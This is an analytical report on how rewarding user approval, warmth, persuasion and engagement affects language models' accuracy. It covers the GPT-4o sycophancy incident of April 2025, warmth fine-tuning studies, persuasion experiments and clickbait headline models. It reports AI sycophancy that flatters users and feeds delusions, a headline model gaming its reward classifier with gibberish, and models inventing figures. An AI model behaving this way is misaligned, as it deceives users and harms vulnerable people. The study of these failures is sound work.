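The most important finding for accuracy is in an appendix. Han and colleagues read through messages that had received hearts and found three common kinds: encouraging messages, pleasant endings, and factual answers that users perceived as correct. But the trained reward model "appears to be poor at discriminating factual vs. non-factual responses", and they concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

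They give no figure for how poor it was. They also don't report a factual error rate for any of the three chatbots, so we don't know whether training on hearts made the answers less accurate. The average length of a message changed by no more than 2%, so differences in length probably wouldn't have distorted a comparison much. Anyone with access to the three models could have made that comparison by asking each the same few thousand factual questions.

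If hearts are unrelated to truth, a reward model that predicts them won't score false answers higher, and choosing answers by its predictions will leave accuracy about where it was. In the earlier worked example, selection reduced accuracy only because false answers were more likely to be striking. Any loss here would have to be indirect, caused by the smaller share of the reward left for helpfulness or by some side effect of the cheerful tone.

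Some evidence suggests that training on user reactions could reduce accuracy indirectly. The reward model sometimes penalised the chatbot for refusing a request even when refusal was right, since users rarely give hearts to refusals, and filtering the training data hardly helped. An honest "I don't know" could be penalised in the same way. The chatbot would then attempt more questions it couldn't answer and get more wrong, even if no user preferred false answers to true ones. Han and colleagues did not test this, but they recommend checking factuality separately before releasing a model rather than relying on predicted hearts alone.

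### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on live users' reactions was an accident. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself.

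For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many candidate versions of ChatGPT, then ran A/B tests with users on the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. The clear winner was a version known inside the company as HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

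OpenAI didn't include this detail in its own account, where it wrote only that the users who tried the model seemed to like it. The detail means that users' reactions probably influenced the final model twice. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped train the candidate models, and users' preferences and return visits then helped OpenAI choose between them. The second step is best-of-n selection again, applied to whole models instead of single answers. Selecting from only a handful of candidates can't change the result very much, but here it changed the result in the same direction as the training.

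The people who tested the model by hand were less happy. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that HH felt off, too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI writes that some expert testers found the behaviour slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees, however, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

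OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its other tests looked good and users liked the model, so it followed the users' judgment. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints about flattery started almost at once. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

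OpenAI later said it was wrong to launch the model. It had known for some time that people might reward flattery, but it still treated their approval as a reason to overrule its testers. Users in the small A/B test liked the model, but it drew criticism after its public release. This may be partly because the loudest critics were not typical users. People who enjoy one compliment may also trust the product less once they see that it compliments everybody.

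### How much of it the thumbs explain

OpenAI's explanation was that the primary reward had been weakened, but it offered this only as an early assessment. Its post-mortem does not compare a version trained with the thumbs signal to one trained without it. In the employees' blunter account, reported by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated found that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

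The version OpenAI returned to complicates both explanations. It dated from late March and was one of the recent updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, complained were too sycophantic. If that version was already too flattering, the changes introduced in April can't have been the whole cause. But OpenAI may already have been using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in some other way. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, describes this feedback as a normal part of how the company shapes its models.

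According to the post-mortem, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The post-mortem does not report a measured rise in false claims or a figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become. OpenAI tested for hallucination (stating invented things as fact), but used the results mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch. It has since promised to treat hallucination and deception as reasons to stop a release.

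Anecdotal evidence from the same period includes some sensational false claims. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT told an accountant he was living in a computer simulation, and told a recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to it. These cases are serious, but reporters went looking for them among some 800 million weekly users, over a spring and summer in which OpenAI changed the model more than once. The cases therefore don't show how common such answers were, or whether rewarding thumbs-up made them more common.

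The public noticed the flattery within a weekend, because anyone can recognise a compliment they haven't earned. A rise of a few percentage points in false claims would have been much harder to spot, and the people best able to spot it would have been those who already knew the answers and so didn't need to ask.

### Return visits as a remedy

In its first statement, OpenAI attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with errors that users later discover, but not with errors they never notice. For example, a traveller who is falsely told that a booking has been made would rate the answer well at first, but badly a week later, after finding out that there is no booking.

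It also depends on what the company counts as long-term satisfaction. Return visits are the easiest thing to count, and HH had done well on those. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it judged success less by time spent or clicks than by whether users had done what they came for. It added that it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That inference is weak. Chai raised retention by 30% in an app where people talk to fictional characters, so people evidently return for reasons other than getting correct answers.

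The commercial pressure also remains. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This was a business target, and there is no evidence that anyone used it as a training reward.

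Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model every day, and some of them protested that its successor was colder. Their loyalty to GPT-4o doesn't show that its answers were good.

### What the companies' own rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and these now address engagement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) commits the company to optimizing for benefit to the user, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. This reasonably leaves room for time on the site that does benefit the user, but someone has to decide which time qualifies.

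OpenAI revised the Model Spec that October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the five values that now organise it, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The assistant that pretended to have booked a flight would fail that standard, however highly its users rated it.

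The new Spec also comes close to describing the problem with a thumbs-up button. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its statement that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people when they most need its abilities. Under the Spec, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, or after more time to think, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Without this limit, a company could justify almost any answer by saying that users would approve of it on reflection.

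Mowshowitz, a writer who has followed these documents closely, thinks the new version is similar in substance to the old one. His main criticism is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. Choosing between a pleasing answer and an accurate one is often difficult, because the accurate answer may be uncertain and the user may be upset.

Anthropic's constitution distinguishes between friendship and compulsion. To train a model on that distinction, a developer would need to find out why users came back, for example by asking them later whether they were glad they did. Asking them is slower than counting visits, and their answers would have their own biases.

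These documents describe how a model should behave, but not how much weight each reward gets in training, and those weights can lead the model to behave differently. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy in April 2025, but the company released a sycophantic model that month because its release process didn't check for sycophancy.

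## Training for warmth and for persuasion

Han and colleagues found that their chatbot became more cheerful as it learned to earn hearts, but they did not report whether it also made more factual errors. Other researchers have found that warmth and persuasiveness, two qualities of an engaging answer, can both come with more factual errors, though apparently not because readers prefer falsehoods.

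### Making five models warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 ChatGPT answers from 1,617 real conversations. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each answer in the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend without changing the facts, then trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers. This method, supervised fine-tuning, uses no reward, so the experiment tests how learning a warm style affects a model. It doesn't test whether rewarding a model based on users' reactions would teach it that style, though Han's results suggest it could.

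The researchers tested each model before and after this training on 500 trivia questions, 500 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, 500 medical questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. They took the medical questions from exams and reworded them so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. GPT-4o graded the answers.

The warm models made more errors than the original models on all four sets. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on the misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points after adjustment for differences between tasks and models. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task, so the average rise was a relative increase of about 60%.

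The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, a rise of 10 to 30 points, which describes the models and situations with the worst results. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), breaks the results down by model and by what else the user said. Only about a third of the 90 combinations had a rise of 10 points or more, and most of those came from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

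| Model | Errors on plain questions, before → after | When the user stated a false belief | When the user was also sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 29.3% → 29.5% | 33.3% → 38.5% | 33.6% → 48.6% |
| Mistral-Small | 17.0% → 32.1% | 24.4% → 37.8% | 25.5% → 39.4% |
| Qwen-32b | 17.3% → 27.0% | 21.1% → 34.3% | 23.2% → 50.7% |
| Llama-70b | 21.5% → 26.3% | 28.3% → 32.7% | 28.1% → 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% → 12.2% | 10.6% → 17.4% | 10.8% → 17.7% |

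For the middle column, the researchers added a wrong answer to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Across all versions of the questions, warmth training raised the error rate by 11.0 percentage points when the user stated a false belief and by 7.6 points when the user didn't. Only the difference, about 3.4 points, is extra sycophancy, so most of the increase doesn't depend on the user stating a false belief.

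For the last column, the researchers also added a remark such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." Sadness made the effect of warmth worse even without a false belief, with an average rise in errors of 11.9 points. It greatly increased the harm from warmth training in Qwen-32b and both Llama models, but in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, warmth training did less harm on sad messages than on plain ones. Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot did not change the effect significantly. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the effect of warmth shrank to 5.2 points.

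### Ruling out other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues also gave the models a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and a set of mathematics problems. Four of the five did about as well as before on both. Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, even though its accuracy on the plain questions had barely changed. For the other models, the training does not seem to have erased much knowledge. The problem seems to lie in the models' answers rather than their knowledge, as with the simulated shop assistant that Liang and colleagues trained.

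Length did not explain the effect of warmth either. Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. But adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The treatment of refusals could also have distorted the comparison. On every task except disinformation, the researchers excluded questions that a model declined to answer. The original Llama models each declined more than 600 medical prompts, while the warm versions declined about 50. If the extra questions the warm models answered were unusually hard, that would partly explain their lower accuracy. But GPT-4o, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b also became less accurate overall, although GPT-4o declined about as many medical prompts after warmth training as before it, and the other two declined slightly more.

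As the most important control, the researchers trained cold versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Qwen-32b and GPT-4o changed little, while Llama-70b improved. If fine-tuning on these conversations reduced accuracy by itself, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

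The comparison is most reliable for Qwen-32b and Llama-70b, because their warm and cold versions were trained with identical settings. Cold training made GPT-4o unstable, so the researchers lowered the learning rate so that each example changed the model less. This may partly explain why the cold GPT-4o stayed so close to the original.

### Tone or agreement?

The cold models rule out the training process as the cause, but they don't show which part of the warm examples made the models less accurate. Besides a friendly tone, the instructions for rewriting the answers asked GPT-4o to validate the user's feelings, provide reassurance and encouragement, and offer comfort with "challenging or complicated information". None of this requires agreeing with a false claim, but a model trained on thousands of answers that begin by validating the user may learn to validate whatever the user says.

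The cold examples can't show whether tone or validation is responsible, because the researchers added and removed the two together. According to the 2025 version, they made the cold answers by having GPT-4o strip the warmth, including reassurance and validation, from the warm ones. This was a good way to rule out factual errors in the rewriting as an explanation. If the warm rewrites had introduced mistakes, many would have remained in the cold answers, and the cold models would have learned them too.

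Agreeing with users can't be the whole explanation, since most of the additional errors occurred when the user had stated no belief. A warm version of GPT-4o named the Second World War as the deadliest war in which the United States did not take part, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it. That answer seems unlikely to please anyone. The model may have learned during its earlier training to associate friendly conversation with less careful statements. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people's writing often sacrifices honesty for warmth, and that raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness. Fine-tuning could strengthen either pattern, but the experiment doesn't test where the pattern came from.

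The researchers also tried telling the original models to be warm, using much the same instructions. This had weaker and less consistent effects. In the 2025 results, Qwen-32b lost 4 points of accuracy on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70b, however, became 4 points more accurate on plain questions and did better than the uninstructed version in 15 of the 18 conditions. The instruction may have produced less warmth than training did. Still, the Llama-70b result shows that a model can follow an instruction to sound like a caring friend without becoming less accurate.

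A better test would train models on warm answers that disagree with the user. If these models stayed accurate, that would suggest that validation had caused much of the harm. Ibrahim and colleagues propose such answers, for example from skilled therapists, as a possible remedy, but did not try them. They also did not test newer models, and the companies that build the leading chatbots use more elaborate training that may balance warmth and accuracy better.

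None of this training aimed to make answers more interesting, and GPT-4o was instructed to add as little as possible in its rewrites. But one published sample answer shows how rewarding interesting answers could lead to errors. Asked in which North African country the fashion designer Yves Saint Laurent was born, the warm Qwen-32b correctly answered Algeria, then added a "fun fact" that his family had moved to France when he was six months old. He actually grew up in Algeria and left for Paris in his late teens.

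The grading rule counted an answer as correct if any part of it matched the right answer, so an embellishment like this would not have counted as an error. The study measured how often models got the question right, not the share of their claims that were true. One example can't show whether warmth training made false embellishments more common. But a study of interesting answers would have to check every claim, because the most interesting detail in an answer is often one the user didn't ask for.

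### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities had 19 models argue with British adults about 707 political positions, and checked every claim the models made. Their paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, was published in *Science* in December 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation. Across the three experiments, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times.

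Each model argued for an assigned position, whether or not the participant already agreed with it. This kind of persuasion is almost the opposite of sycophancy, because the model succeeds by changing what the user thinks.

The researchers built a reward model by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far the user's opinion would move. At each turn, the arguing model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-n selection, as in Chai's app, and it leaves the arguing model unchanged. They also tried fine-tuning models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

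The paper's headline figure is a gain in persuasiveness of up to 51% from post-training, meaning any training or selection added after a model's initial training. The 51% gain was for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model given post-training, whose persuasive effect rose from 5.9 points to 9.0 when the reward model chose its replies. The gain was 28% for the much larger Llama-3.1-405B and averaged about 6% for the commercial models.

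To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from about 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. The scores correlated closely (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages, though all the messages came from a single model. The model with web search may also have given low scores to some true claims that were too obscure to find online.

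| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of claims rated accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies, two Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Reward model chooses replies, commercial models in the third experiment | +0.8 | −0.3 (not significant) |
| Llama models imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
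| Ten times the computing power in initial training, open models | +1.8 | +5.0 |

Hackenburg and colleagues write that where these methods made models more persuasive, they "systematically decreased factual accuracy", but the table supports a weaker claim. Choosing persuasive replies made the Llama models slightly less accurate and had no clear effect on the accuracy of the commercial models. Among models with the same later training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

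The largest loss of accuracy in the table is between two versions of GPT-4o, and the researchers' reward played no part in it. The researchers believe the two versions are about equal in size, but the newer one made more false claims when it argued. It dates from 27 March 2025, so it is probably the version OpenAI restored after withdrawing its sycophantic update that April. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training to explain the difference.

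### More claims, and more of them wrong

The researchers also varied the instructions by giving each model one of eight prompts. Most described a persuasive technique, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values or asking about the user's views before arguing. A basic prompt just told the model to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective prompt, which told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The paper's figure of 27% is the relative difference between these two results.

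The information prompt cost far more accuracy than the reward model did. These are the results from the third experiment.

| Model | Claims per conversation, other prompts → information prompt | Share rated accurate | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
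| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

The additional claims were much less accurate than the ones the models made anyway. Under the other prompts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made roughly 7 true claims and 2 false ones per conversation. Under the information prompt, it made about 17 true and 11 false. Nearly half of the additional claims were therefore false, compared with about a fifth of the original ones. The same rough calculation puts the false share of additional claims at about 18% for the older GPT-4o, 34% for GPT-4.5 and 72% for Grok-3. We would expect this if a model uses its best evidence first and then has to make more claims.

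Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The correlation between density and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight prompts this estimate is very uncertain (interval 0.09 to 0.99). Participants' ratings of how much they had learned showed the same pattern. Across all conditions in the study, density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness.

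Claim density explains little of the reward model's success, though. When the reward model chose replies for the Llama models, they made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would add about 0.35 points of persuasion, but the actual gain was 2.3 points. The reward model must have picked up other features of persuasive replies, which the paper doesn't identify.

The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Each participant in these conversations therefore received nearly seven false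 claims instead of about one, but also about 16 true claims instead of 5. So a fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that people receive less true information. The true claims may still give a misleading picture, since every model had instructions to argue for one side.

### Did the false claims do the persuading?

These results have two possible explanations. False claims may be more persuasive than true ones, because a model that makes things up can say whatever suits the argument. A reward for persuasion would then favour falsehood directly. Alternatively, any claim may help to persuade, whether true or false. The reward would then favour quantity, and accuracy would fall only because the model is trying to produce so many claims.

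Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not significantly change persuasion, which fell by 0.7 points.

This is a weak test, because the instruction to lie added so few false claims. Models in that experiment made about nine claims per conversation under the information prompt, so an increase of 2.5 percentage points is roughly one more false claim in every four conversations. Even if false claims were twice as persuasive as true ones, so few extra claims would hardly have changed anyone's opinion. Still, the result makes it unlikely that telling a model to fabricate is a powerful way to persuade people.

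The researchers also tested whether falsehood is persuasive in itself. Across all their conditions, they predicted the average change in opinion from the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. With the total held fixed, they could estimate the effect of replacing a true claim with a false one. This effect was not significantly positive in any of the three experiments. However, conditions with many claims also tended to have many false ones, which makes the two effects hard to separate, so the analysis could have missed a modest advantage for false claims.

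Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations made them 4.9 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive. Under the information prompt, more than half of Grok-3's claims were inaccurate, but it persuaded people less than GPT-4.5, which made fewer claims and got most of them right. Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself.

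The by-product explanation fits the evidence better. It would also explain why the reward model reduced accuracy so little. If false claims are about as persuasive as true ones, choosing the most persuasive of 12 replies should leave accuracy roughly unchanged, and accuracy barely changed. The large losses came from an instruction that changed what the models wrote. A model trained directly on persuasion might learn to make more claims because they persuade better, and lose accuracy in the same way, but this experiment only used the reward model to choose among replies.

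The by-product explanation is only partly reassuring. If false claims persuaded participants about as much as true ones, participants either did not notice the errors or did not mind them. A reward based on their opinions would then not discourage a model from making false claims when it ran out of true ones. But a developer who removed the false claims would lose only as much persuasion as by removing the same number of true ones.

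An interesting answer is not necessarily persuasive. Storytelling was the technique closest to entertainment, and models instructed to use it were no more persuasive than those given the basic prompt. Participants chose to talk for about seven turns, though they needed only two to be paid. The researchers take this as a sign that the conversations engaged them, but nobody trained the models to be engaging.

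A reward for interest might not create the same pressure for more claims, because one well-chosen detail can hold a reader's attention better than twenty-five statistics. The danger would return if the reward kept favoring surprising details on subjects where the model had learned only a few. For example, a model that could give only six astonishing true facts about octopuses could meet a request for five, but would be four short if the request were for ten.

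## Models trained to win clicks, upvotes and simulated readers

A few researchers have trained models by rewarding text that draws comments, upvotes or likes, which is closer to what an editor chasing readers wants than warmth or persuasion. Some of them found more false statements afterwards. The best-known figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, but it comes from one of two models, and the other model's rate fell.

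### Rewarding headlines that draw comments

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, trained a model to write sensational headlines. To score sensationalism, they first trained a small classifier on about 350,000 Chinese headlines. Half were real headlines that had drawn many comments on Tencent News. The other half came from a summarising program, whose headlines they expected to be duller. On 100 headlines labelled by people, the classifier matched the majority label 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

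When they used this score as the reward, the headline-writing program soon learned to exploit it. One of its headlines, about design principles for wearable devices, ended "this message message pity introduction", and the classifier gave it 0.99996 out of 1. The researchers dealt with this by also training the program to imitate real headlines. The program mostly learned to copy an article's real headline if it was already sensational, and mostly followed the reward if it was dull.

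Ten people then judged each headline for 50 articles. They called the new system's headlines sensational in 60.8% of their judgements, compared with 42.6% for the same program without the reward. The original headlines, written by people, got 57.8%, but 500 judgements of each set are too few to show a real difference between that and 60.8%.

Xu and colleagues didn't check whether the headlines were true. Many of their examples are sensational but don't add a false claim. One puts "In Serious Trouble!" in front of an accurate report that a Nikon camera leaves black spots on photographs, and another asks whether India will become the next China. A third says that Yu Yongfu had abused UC, a Chinese software company, online and called it disgusting. This is probably wrong, because Yu was the head of UC, but the paper doesn't include the article to check it against. The program without the reward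 may have made similar mistakes.

A year later, Song, Shuai and colleagues (2020), in *Attractive or Faithful?*, tried to reward both qualities at once. Their system picks a sentence from a news article and rewrites it as a headline. The reward adds two scores, one for predicted popularity and one for overlap with the real headline. For the popularity score, they trained a program to predict whether a *Daily Mail* headline would get more comments than the median, and it was right 65% of the time.

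The overlap score, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Suppose the real headline is "Police arrest man over stolen painting". The false headline "Police release man over stolen painting" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83, while "Officers detain suspect in art theft" is true but scores 0. The score helps keep headlines on topic, but it often fails to distinguish true headlines from false ones.

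On that measure, the new system scored 29.5 out of 100 and the best earlier system 30.3. In a survey of 73 people, the new headlines got 77 votes for relevance and the earlier system's got 74. People preferred to click on the new headlines in 236 of 374 choices (63%). The abstract gives 71%, which seems to be how much larger the new system's 63% share is than the other system's 37%.

Song and colleagues concluded that they had made headlines more attractive while keeping them faithful. Their evidence shows that the headlines stayed on topic, but two of the three sample headlines in the paper contain mistakes that relevance votes wouldn't necessarily penalise. One attributes the news of a *Planet Earth* sequel to the programme itself ("says sweeping documentary"). Another says that designers "create naked women and abandoned babies into their ranges", for a story about luggage and handbags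 with provocative designs.

The popularity predictor is also a doubtful measure of the result. It rated 44% of the new headlines as attractive, 35% of the earlier system's and only 25% of the real ones. By definition, about half the headlines in its training data were popular, so a predictor that worked well should have rated many more of the real ones as attractive. The new system was also trained to score well on this predictor, so its high score is partly a result of that training.

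Both headline-writing models are tiny by current standards and lack a chatbot's general knowledge. Each received the article as input, which should make accuracy easier. The most famous experiment of this type also supplied the article, but used modern language models and a simulated audience.

### Twenty simulated readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and get likes. Each model has about 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on one good graphics card. The paper's name comes from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about competitions that push everyone into doing something harmful.

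In the social media task, the model received a news article from CNN or the *Daily Mail*, with instructions to write a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". It wrote two posts for each of 1,024 articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 readers, each with a short biography, and each reader picked which of the two posts they would like. Several of the sample readers are film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

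El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate whichever post most of the 20 readers preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that post. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the readers' comments on both posts. El and Zou expected these comments to teach the model which parts of a post had worked.

They then tested the trained models on another 1,024 articles. The simulated readers preferred posts by Qwen trained with text feedback to posts by the untrained Qwen 57.5% of the time, and the figure for Llama was 52.4%. The "7.5% engagement boost" in the paper's abstract is the number of percentage points by which Qwen's figure exceeds 50%.

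To look for disinformation, the researchers gave GPT-4o each post with its article and asked whether the post introduced "numbers, statistics, or any quantitative claims" that the article did not explicitly contain. The share of Qwen's posts that did so rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

Out of 1,024 posts from each model, those containing an invented number rose from 17 to 49 for Qwen and fell from 80 to 57 for Llama after training. Qwen's count after training was still lower than Llama's before or after. Across both models, the share of posts with an invented number rose from 4.7% to 5.2%. The paper instead averages the two models' relative changes, which gives Qwen much more weight because its initial count was so low.

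*"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, is mostly about the name, but one commenter mocked the "spurious precision" of 188.6%. The complaint is fair, because the increase would have been 172% if GPT-4o had flagged 18 of the untrained Qwen's posts instead of 17.

### The same test with a different audience

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table gives the share of posts with a number that wasn't in the article.

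| Model | Simulated readers | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Biographies | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen | Demographic profiles | 2.7% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama | Biographies | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama | Demographic profiles | 5.9% | 4.4% | 5.7% |

All eight trained models won more than half of their comparisons with the untrained versions. Three invented numbers more often than before training, and five did so less often. With demographic readers, Llama trained with text feedback won 55.8% of its comparisons and invented slightly fewer numbers than before training. In these simulations, a model could become more popular without becoming less accurate.

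The untrained column also shows roughly how much these figures vary by chance. An untrained model hasn't learned from either audience, so its rate should be the same in both rows. But Qwen's rate differs by 1.0 percentage points between the rows and Llama's by 1.9, about what we would expect from chance with samples this size. The decrease of 2.3 points in Llama's first row isn't much larger. Qwen's rise to 4.8% is harder to attribute to chance, especially because it happened with both audiences. Measured from Qwen's untrained rate in the second row, though, the increase is 77% instead of 189%.

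El and Zou report a spread for each result, but they got it by running GPT-4o's check three times, so it measures how consistent the judge was rather than how much the results would change if the models were retrained.

The researchers acknowledge that the effect appears with both audiences but varies in strength with the behaviour and the audience. Their most consistent result is that populist language in the election speeches, such as promises to "fight for the people", increased in all eight trained models, by between 6% and 25%. Such language was common to begin with, which makes the increase easier to measure. Qwen's rate, for example, rose from 26.7% to 30.0% with rejection fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the reward changed the models' style, but it doesn't show that the speeches became less accurate, because a populist speech can be accurate.

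### More numbers, or worse ones?

One of the paper's examples suggests how Qwen's rate might have risen. An article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post said only that the blast had injured many. After rejection fine-tuning, the post correctly gave 78 dead and 180 injured. After text feedback, it gave 80 dead, which GPT-4o counted as disinformation.

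The first post contained no numbers, so it couldn't get one wrong. If the simulated readers liked specific figures, the model would learn to include more of them, and some would be wrong. The share of posts with an error could then rise even if each number were as reliable as before. This would be the same side effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found when they told models to include many facts. El and Zou don't report how many numbers the posts contained, so it's unclear whether this happened.

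Some arithmetic supports this explanation. Each post that the model learned to imitate was the winner of a pair. If 1.66% of posts contain an invented number, about 3.3% of pairs include such a post, so at most 3.3% of winning posts could contain one, even if those posts always won. Qwen reached 4.0% with rejection fine-tuning and 4.8% with text feedback, which is more than readers could produce just by picking posts with invented numbers. Perhaps the model learned a broader habit, such as using figures more often. The true starting rate may also have been higher than 1.66%. If it was 2.7%, the limit for winning posts would be 5.3%, above both of Qwen's rates.

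To identify disinformation, GPT-4o checked only for new numbers, so it would have missed an invented quotation, motive or culprit. It might also have flagged a correct statement that someone had been in office for 12 years if that figure was calculated from two dates. Rounding 78 up to 80 is a real error, particularly when people have died, but most readers of a headline about a 188.6% rise in disinformation would expect something worse.

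### An instruction without a reward

El and Zou stress that these behaviours appeared even though they had told the models to be truthful. All the versions had that instruction, including the untrained ones, so the rates of 1.7% and 7.8% already include some failures to follow it. Nothing in the training enforced the instruction. The simulated readers saw two posts but not the article, so they could not know that one of the death tolls was wrong and prefer the post that had it right.

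A developer testing whether engagement and accuracy conflict would need readers who might notice errors. El and Zou similarly suggest repeating the work with real people, who can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims.

### The figures in the abstract

The abstract also reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. According to the paper's tables, the vote gain comes from Llama trained with text feedback, while the other two figures come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The social media figures come from the same model and training method. El and Zou's published abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference,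 has the same numbers.

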